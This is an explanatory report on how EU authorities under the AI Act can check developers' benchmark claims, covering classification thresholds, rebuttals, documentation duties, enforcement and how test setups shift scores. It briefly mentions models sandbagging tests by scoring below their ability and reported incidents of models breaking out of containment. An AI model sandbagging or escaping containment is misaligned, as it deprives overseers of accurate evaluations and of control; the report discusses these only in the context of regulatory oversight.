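# Verifying AI developers' benchmark claims in the EU before official test methods exist

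## Who reports the scores and who can check them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks might be physics questions, software bugs to fix, or requests the model should refuse. The scoring rule turns the model's responses into a number, usually a percentage. AI developers run benchmarks on their own models and publish the results, often on the day a new model goes on sale. A benchmark claim is a developer's statement, to the public or to a regulator, that a named model reached a stated score or rank on a benchmark.

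Benchmark claims can carry legal weight in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market a "provider". Every provider must keep some documentation, but providers of a "model with systemic risk" have considerably more obligations. A model falls into that category mainly because it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Benchmark scores are one kind of evidence for such capabilities, so the results of a company's own tests can affect its obligations to the regulator.

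The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. There is no public sign that the Commission has adopted an official method for benchmarking the models.

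### From the test run to the regulator's file

Suppose a company has finished training a model and picks a benchmark of 500 questions. Its engineers first choose the test setup, which is everything besides the model that affects a score: the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts at each question, the computing budget and the grader (a person, a program or another AI model). They then run the test, and the grader marks 430 answers correct. The company now has every prompt and answer, as well as the item-level results, which show which questions the model got right or wrong.

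A developer's launch post typically gives a bare score, such as "86%", and perhaps a footnote with the number of attempts. A chart compares the score with rivals' scores, some measured by the company itself and others copied from the rivals' own posts. The post may leave out benchmarks on which the model did badly.

Developers' claims can be loosely defined. According to the website Pulse-Z, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 was better than its previous model at refusing questions that nobody can decisively resolve. Anyone checking this claim has to find out which questions OpenAI used and who decided that they had no firm answer.

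All providers must document certain information and supply it to the authorities or to companies that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can also ask for more. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI). In the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of containment. Those requests concerned loss of control over models, not benchmark scores, but an official could use the same kind of request to get the 500 prompts and answers behind the 86%.

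The AI Office may see a company's score on the same benchmark twice, in its advertising and in its documentation, and the two scores may come from different runs. The company might test the model again after a late round of training and update only one of them.

Some of the choices behind a score may never appear in the file in a recognisable form. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that testing a model for safety involves deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She argues that providers decide this by their own criteria and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. Hers is an opinion piece about safety testing, but the point also applies to ordinary benchmarks. A team might run a test five times and report the best run, and a reader could not tell this from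 the "86%" alone.

### Four things "verification" can mean

Someone who asks for the 86% to be verified may be asking any of four questions, and evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

1. Was the test run as described? This is a question about a past event. The answer lies in the company's logs: the prompts, the answers, the grader's marks and any runs that the company left out.
2. Does a re-run give the same score? A re-run is a repeat of the benchmark by someone other than the developer. It needs access to the model and enough detail about the test setup to copy it.
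3. Does the score reflect ability? A model can score too high because of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in its training data. It can also score too low through sandbagging, which means scoring below true ability on purpose, whether the developer or the model causes it.
4. Was the tested model the one on sale? Companies keep several versions of a model and change them after launch, so a true score may belong to a version that no customer can use.

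A company can report its score honestly, and an outside laboratory can reproduce it, even though the score overstates how well the model handles questions it has not seen. Suppose the company's logs are in perfect order and both get 86% on a 500-question test, but 100 of the questions had leaked into the training data and the model answered all of them from memory. On the other 400 it got 330 right, which is 82.5%. If the laboratory got 79% instead, that would not prove the company had exaggerated, because the laboratory may have used plainer prompts or a smaller computing budget.

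Different people can answer each question. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can attempt a re-run. Only the company, or a regulator with power to demand records, can see how the original test went. Whether the score reflects ability depends partly on the training data, which providers guard closely, and partly on the quality of the questions. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, for the finding that current evaluations often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. That can happen because the test results are inflated or because the test conditions differ too much from the conditions of use, and even a flawless audit of the company's logs would not fix the second problem.

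### The Joint Research Centre's review of benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, reviewed about 110 studies that had identified shortcomings in AI benchmarking. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson and colleagues, presents the review, and the JRC's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises it. The reviewers drew on several disciplines and considered only benchmarks that run as software, without a person taking part. They sorted the problems into nine connected categories, which they present as reasons for caution.

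Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The reviewers found that many benchmarks lack it, and that some do not even clearly define what they are meant to assess, so no one can judge whether they succeed. The problem is worst for concepts such as fairness and bias, which have no stable set of right answers to mark against, and a precise-looking score can give false certainty.

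The reviewers also say that many benchmarks have commercial origins. A company that uses a benchmark to show customers what its product can do has little reason to look for faults in the benchmark. Competition adds to the problem. Researchers use the term "SOTA-chasing" (from "state of the art") for pursuing the top score for its own sake and neglecting the insight the test was supposed to give.

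Once the leading models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. New benchmarks take time to build and introduce, so warnings about a model's risks may come late.

According to Pulse-Z, the review also found that many benchmarks test single, narrow tasks that reveal little about performance in complex settings, and that many are closed to inspection and vulnerable to manipulation. The same article warns that a model that does well on an English-language benchmark may do worse in the EU's 23 other official languages.

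The Joint Research Centre's advice takes the form of conditions that a benchmark should meet before anyone relies on it:

- The benchmark is transparent and well documented.
- Its tasks, metrics and marking procedures have clear definitions, so that a score cannot misrepresent what the model can do.
- Its design takes account of different perspectives and cultural contexts.
- It covers real-world abilities and media other than text.
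- Its makers keep assessing how people might misuse it, and they change the questions over time to prevent gaming, sandbagging and contamination.
- There is a rigorous procedure for validating results and for updating them as models improve.
- It records errors and unintended consequences alongside performance.

For policymakers the JRC concludes that an important task will be to help assess which benchmarks meet these conditions and deserve trust.

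All 110 studies found fault with benchmarks, so their number shows how many kinds of fault researchers have documented but can't be used to estimate what share of benchmarks is unsound. Some of the conditions are also more relevant to the 86% than others. Most concern whether a score reflects ability. Documentation would help someone find out how a test was carried out, and a validation procedure could include re-runs, but none of the conditions deals with whether the tested model is the one on sale. The conditions are criteria for choosing a benchmark, so an official who had chosen a good one would still need a procedure for checking the score a particular company reports.

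### Who is there to do the checking

Reports of the AI Office's size differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people on 28 July 2026. Two days later, Soares reported figures from a Commission official, who counted 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had "over 40" members, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The "evaluation unit" is almost certainly the AI safety unit, and the spread from 36 to just over 40 is consistent with counting on different days. The unit handles every systemic risk that the Act covers,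 from biological weapons to cyberattacks, so checking benchmark scores is at most part of its work.

More staff are coming, though probably later than some headlines implied. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional people as part of an expansion already under way, but Soares reported the same 38 as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* is consistent with the later timing, reporting 71 people in the two enforcement units together and about 40 more posts expected during 2027. That total would still fall well short of the 160 supervisory staff by 2030 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended, as cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that criticism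 of the pace and resourcing of enforcement continued in October.

The Office now has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford's computer science department, whose remit includes model testing and evaluation. The post was hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it was still vacant the year after applications closed, as was the post of head of the safety unit.

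In June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts outside the AI Office. The panel's remit covers model classification and evaluation methods, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members serve for two years and may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. If a third of the panel (20 members) supports the request, they can ask the AI Office to demand information from a provider. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The Commission may also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

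This gives the Commission access to expertise but not a testing laboratory. Members are paid only for specific tasks that the AI Office has requested, and the panel is new, having first met in person on 23 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) records an afternoon of discussion on "scoping the panel's initial work" in several areas, including evaluations.

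### The €9 million tender

The Commission is paying contractors for much of the technical work. It opened a tender in July 2025, with bids due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the value as €9,080,000, in six lots. Five lots each cover one kind of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software, cloud support and methods for running benchmarks, especially agentic ones, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists €1.8 million for the CBRN lot, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control, which leaves about €3.5 million for the other three.

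Two lead contractors announced their selection in February 2026. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the CBRN work with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. Over three years they will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on harmful manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis leads on sociotechnical risks, with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and others. Its project runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). It is harder to establish who won the lots for cyber offence, loss of control and the agentic interface, and who leads on manipulation.

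The notice for the European Commission's tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* requires contractors for the five risk lots to build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission and to bring existing public evaluations into the same framework. They must also write a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with those tools. Private tests are valuable because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen, but they will not show whether a company really got 86% on a public benchmark. The sixth lot is more useful for that, since it should let officials run other people's benchmarks themselves.

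### What the Commission has and has not adopted

The reference procedure is the closest known thing to an official method, and the contractor's work on it could take up to two more years. Neither the European Commission's August announcement of its enforcement powers nor its November account of the panel's meeting mentions an adopted method for benchmarking general-purpose models. This doesn't prove that none exists. The AI Office may have unpublished working procedures, and it would have good reason not to publish them if it uses private test questions. But neither document tells providers or outside researchers how the Office would check a score today.

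The Commission says it is already well equipped. Responding to criticism after the JRC review came out, a spokesperson said that the AI Office has "state-of-the-art model evaluation capabilities" and carries out internal analyses, as Pulse-Z reports. Some evidence supports this. The Office was one of three members that ran the agentic cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In February 2026, nine AI Office staff and two JRC researchers published a paper on risk evaluations in *Science*. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission's *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), so the paper is not an official method either.

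The Office seems to have people who can run a demanding test. The spokesperson's reply does not address the harder questions of how many such tests a unit of about 40 people can run and what standard it would hold a company's score to. In the same period, the Commission was also looking to buy software and methods for running agentic benchmarks, which suggests that it saw a gap there.

Harmonised standards might one day provide official test methods. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Standards are late for a different part of the AI Act, the rules on "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules and tied the delay to the readiness of standards, as Lawfare explains.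 The rules now apply from December 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

Providers of those models may rely on a voluntary code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and that Meta has not.

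## What benchmark results decide under the AI Act

### Classification

A benchmark score can have its largest legal effect when the AI Act sorts general-purpose models into those with systemic risk and those without. *Article 51* (European Commission online text, consolidated to 27 July 2026) puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also put a model in the category by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel. The article does not specify a benchmark, a pass mark or who must run the test.

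In practice, the Act classifies models mostly by training compute rather than by benchmark results. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, used to train a model, including those used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if this total exceeds 10^25. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, describes this measure as one of several relevant approximations for what a model can do. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but one that providers can estimate fairly easily.

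The Act's drafters did not intend compute to be the only criterion. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, "when necessary", to adjust the threshold and to supplement benchmarks and indicators as the state of the art changes. (A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states.) Under Recital 111, the benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and few of those in the Joint Research Centre's review would obviously meet that high standard. The Commission had adopted no such act when it wrote its guidelines in July 2025, and a year later the consolidated article still had the threshold at 10^25. The Commission may still have adopted one since the guidelines, because an act that only added benchmarks could be a separate law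 and leave the article's wording unchanged.

Without a delegated act, the duty to notify has a gap below the compute threshold. A model might be trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, a fifth less than the threshold, and still equal the best models on every major benchmark. It would have high-impact capabilities by the Act's definition, and so belong in the systemic-risk category as soon as it reached that level. But under the Commission's guidelines, only compute figures trigger the duty to notify until a delegated act adds something else, so the provider would not have to tell anyone. A court might be stricter, because the guidelines do not bind providers, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, and the article on notification refers to high-impact capabilities themselves.

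The Commission's remedy for such a model is to designate it. Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces in a version older than the July 2026 text, lists seven matters that the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
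- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end-users

The item on benchmarks also covers how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use. The annex gives no weights or formula for combining its criteria, so the Commission could designate a model that has mediocre scores but very many users. It could also rely mainly on scores, but would then have to defend them if the provider went to court.

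For the earlier question of whether a model is "general-purpose", the Commission looks at whether training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Benchmarks currently play no formal part in this assessment, but the Commission has reserved the option of using them in future.

### Arguing a model out of the category

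Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. This period can begin before training. Providers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run and to notify it if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it was calculated.

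The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. One way is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute, so a low benchmark score helps its case. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for whatever the provider knows about the model's capabilities at that point, including "actual or forecasted benchmark results". It also strongly advises providers to submit other facts that bear on capability, including the model's architecture and size, the number of training examples, the training techniques, the tools the model is likely to use and the amount of text it can take in at once.

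A developer can forecast a planned model's benchmark scores by training several smaller models, plotting their scores against training compute, and extending the curve to the size of the planned model. An official cannot check this evidence by testing the planned model before it is trained, but could ask for the smaller models' scores and redraw the curve. The official could also compare the forecast with real results after training, but by then the Commission may already have ruled.

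The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission will weigh how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 starts from a better position than one at 5 × 10^25. It will also consider achieved or forecast scores, comparing the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. That level rises as models improve, so a score that leads the field one year may support an exemption the next. The guidelines' rules on rebuttal do not list accepted benchmarks, require a particular test setup or set a margin by which a model must trail the leaders.

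A provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to safeguards it has built or plans to build, because the Commission regards these as ways of managing a systemic risk, not evidence that the risk is absent. A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions may therefore still have high-impact capabilities, and a low score caused by refusals should not count as evidence that it lacks them.

The extra obligations apply while the Commission considers a provider's rebuttal. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts the arguments, the obligations end on the day it informs the provider. Before a rejection, the provider can see a draft of the decision, consult the Commission's file and reply. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially, or if it emerges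 that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. A benchmark result that turned out to come from an unrepresentative test setup could be enough to reopen a case.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. New benchmark results might qualify, especially if newer models now perform much better.

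### What providers have to write down

Benchmark scores also matter for models whose classification nobody disputes. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires providers to keep documentation for the AI Office on how they trained and tested the model and on "the results of its evaluation". Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk.

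Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation and requires more from providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and can use public protocols and tools or other methods. The description must cover the criteria and metrics, according to Springlex's *Annex 11*. Both copies of the text predate the July 2026 changes. A bare "86%" would not meet this requirement, but a company that invented its own test could comply if it described the test properly.

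The Commission could help here by using its power to adopt delegated acts on measurement and calculation methods so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The drafters singled out compute and energy consumption, but the phrase "in particular" leaves some room to argue that the power also covers benchmark results.

Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out evaluations as well as record them. Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. No official protocols exist yet, so a provider has to decide which of the protocols in circulation meet this description, and the AI Office has to decide whether it agrees. The drafters expected evaluation especially before a model's first release.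 The European Commission's *Recital 114* refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so a company can do much of the work itself.

The voluntary code of practice gives its signatories more detailed instructions. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, they send the AI Office a "Model Report" before releasing a model. For evaluations that bear on systemic risk, the report gives the results and explains the tasks, the scoring and the steps testers took to bring out the model's full ability. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each such evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five answers out of 500 would show an official what the questions look like and how the grader marks them, but would not be enough to recalculate the 86%. A general test of physics or coding might not appear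 in the report unless the provider uses it as evidence about a systemic risk.

A provider that does not adhere to the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

All this documentation concerns a "model" in a broad sense. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the main training run starts, including later training and changes after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Two versions with noticeably different scores can therefore be the same model in law. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, but an old score may still count as a score for the same model, even if customers can no longer use the version that was tested.

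### From a question to a fine

The European Commission says its first tool of choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and providers. It expects to hold more of them now that it has formal powers, which it reserves for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The European Commission's first formal step is a request for information. *Article 91* allows it to demand the documentation a provider has to keep, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

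The Office can then test the model. *Article 92* allows this in two situations, but the Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 contains the detailed rules.

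These conditions limit how freely officials can re-run a company's tests with their special access. If a provider persuades the Commission that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the model leaves the systemic-risk category and the Office can't use its power to investigate systemic risks. The Office would have to rely on the compliance ground, for instance by asking whether the provider should have notified it of new facts, and show that the documents didn't settle the question. If the launch post for an ordinary model includes a doubtful score, the Office would likewise need to connect that score to an obligation under the Act. Officials could still buy access like any other customer, but they would see only what customers see.

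If the Office finds a problem, the Commission can require measures to reduce a risk, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or impose a fine. It can also combine a fine with those other steps. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €2 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €60 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

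The grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, refusing access for an evaluation, ignoring a request for information, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The scope of the last ground is unclear. It appears in the same clause as failure to comply with an Article 91 request, which suggests that it covers only replies to such requests. Read more broadly, it would also cover a false benchmark result that a provider volunteered in a rebuttal. Officials can avoid this uncertainty by asking for the same information in a formal request, since a false reply would plainly be punishable.

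### The requests of August 2026

The Commission took the first formal step on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Those duties include evaluation, so some of the questions may have concerned test results, but public accounts do not include their wording.

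Most of what is known about the Commission's questions to AI developers comes from Henna Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she described questions about how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

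A larger group, more than 30 companies according to Euractiv, received questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that these companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. According to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the two companies received questions about the containment incidents after the Commission found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

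None of these accounts mentions a request to substantiate a benchmark score. The questions about external evaluators are the most closely related, because scores are harder to check when a developer gives outsiders little access. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores the first request can expect a second, and a fine if it does not answer that one.

### Two providers with opposite incentives

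Two hypothetical companies, Corvane and Lindholt, use the same 500-question benchmark. Corvane's model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and Corvane accepts that the model has systemic risk. Scoring a few points higher would not add to Corvane's obligations but may win it customers. The model scores 81% with the test setup its engineers had planned. They then try several other prompts and a more lenient grader, choose the best combination after seeing the results, and publish 86%.

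Lindholt's model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, just over the threshold. Lindholt wants to avoid the cost of the extra obligations, so it files a rebuttal. The model scores 80% when it has tools and ample computing power. For the rebuttal, Lindholt tests it without tools, allows one short attempt at each question, and reports 68%.

| Company | Score with a sensible test setup | Score it reports | Audience |
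|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane | 81% | 86% | Customers |
| Lindholt | 80% | 68% | The Commission |

Lindholt's model is one point behind Corvane's, but their reported scores differ by 18. Lindholt's bare test setup accounts for 12 of the extra 17 points and Corvane's exaggeration for five. An official who compares only the reported scores may conclude that Lindholt's model is well behind the most advanced ones. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models, Corvane's advertising has strengthened Lindholt's case, though neither company intended this. To judge the rebuttal properly, the official would have to check Corvane's score too, even though Corvane has not requested anything.

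Both companies reported real test results, and a re-run with the same setup would probably confirm both scores. The Commission's advice that providers describe expected tool use would help expose Lindholt, because customers will use its model with tools. It would help more if officials asked for every run of the benchmark, not only the one in the rebuttal. They could also check Lindholt's marketing. A company that reports 68% to the Commission and 80% to its customers would have to explain the difference, but a careful company would publish no score until the Commission had ruled. If the model itself performs below its ability during tests, the problem is harder still and requires technical methods of detection.

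A single company can also have conflicting incentives. A provider whose model was trained with just under 10^25 operations may attract business by claiming that the model matches the best ones, but the claim also gives the Commission evidence for a designation under Annex XIII. If the claim was false, the provider might have to dispute its own advertising to contest the designation.

### A false score that appears only in an advertisement

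Suppose Corvane goes further and advertises a score of 91%, which no test produced. Its technical documentation gives the true score of 81%, and the company never sends the 91% figure to a regulator. The advertisement alone probably does not breach the AI Act. The duty to document evaluation results covers only the technical documentation, which is correct. The fine for misleading information requires that the company supplied the information to someone, most naturally the Commission. Articles 51 to 55 do not generally ban companies from exaggerating in public.

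The answer changes if Corvane gives the false figure to companies that build on its model or to the AI Office. Article 53 requires Corvane to give those companies information that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If that information includes the 91% figure, Corvane has arguably broken Article 53, and the Commission could fine it. If the AI Office asks about the score under Article 91 and Corvane repeats it, Corvane has given a false answer to a formal request. The Office needs a link to compliance before it can ask, and a public score ten points above the one in the file is a reasonable ground for questioning whether the file is accurate.

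The advertisement also falls under older EU law, regardless of how the AI Act question is resolved. Directive 2005/29 on unfair commercial practices protects consumers, such as someone who pays for a monthly chatbot subscription. It prohibits false information about a product's main characteristics, which expressly include the results of tests carried out on the product. The false claim must also be likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchase or other decision they would not otherwise have made. That could be hard to show if the claim overstates a score by a few points on a benchmark most subscribers have never heard of. It would be easier for a claim such as "the most accurate model in Europe".

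Directive 2006/114 protects businesses against misleading advertising and sets rules for comparisons with competitors. A business that pays to use Corvane's model in its own software might rely on the score, and a rival might lose that customer. Test results are again among the features that count in deciding whether an advertisement misleads. A comparison with a competitor must be objective and concern relevant, verifiable features. A launch-day chart that compares a company's best run with a rival's score from a plainer test setup is open to challenge under this rule, even if every number in it is real.

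National courts and authorities enforce both directives; the AI Office has no role. They can require an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A competitor with a good lawyer may therefore be able to get the evidence behind a benchmark claim disclosed sooner than the AI Office can, since the competitor does not have to show that the score matters for compliance with the AI Act. A judge would still need someone to explain whether 81% or 91% was the right figure and, like the AI Office, would have no official test method to consult.

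## What a reported score leaves unsaid

A judge or the AI Office needs to know how a company got a score of 86% before deciding whether it is right. They need the exact version of the model and the full test setup, including the reasoning budget (how much computing the model may use to reason before it answers), the questions used and any results the company excluded. Most of these details can change a score by several points, and a few can change it by tens of points.

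### The settings behind one number

A company can sell one set of weights (a model's parameters) under two names. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to R&D World (2026). Fable scored lower because its safety filter sometimes stops it partway through a task and hands the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two names are easy to mix up in a table. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Mythos results under "Fable" for two benchmarks and explains this only in a footnote.

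The reasoning budget can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. Medium is the default, according to Artificial Analysis, but the scores in OpenAI's launch post are "the maximum at any effort".

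No fixed adjustment would correct for this, because models respond differently to extra thinking. On FrontierCode Diamond, a coding benchmark, Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% throughout, as Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation. Limits on task length also affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 5.5% on a set of recent software vulnerabilities when limited to 300 turns per vulnerability, and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

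Prompts and tools reach the model through a "harness", the software that presents the task, carries out the model's actions and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. A second harness uses two OpenAI features, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With this second harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The same two features had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

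OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without that caveat. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as an equal basis for comparing companies, and OpenAI argues that its own settings are closer to real use. Both arguments are sound, and the AI Act gives officials a reason to want both scores. They need scores produced under the same conditions for every model to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and scores produced under the conditions customers will have to judge what it can do in practice.

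Companies often publish too little to isolate the effect of a prompt. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it, among other things, to avoid unnecessary test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the benchmark. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, against 47.5% for Sol, but nobody can tell how much the message contributed without a run that omits it.

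Small changes to a question can make a model fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that make changes such as new names, reordered clauses or a different picture layout. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined.

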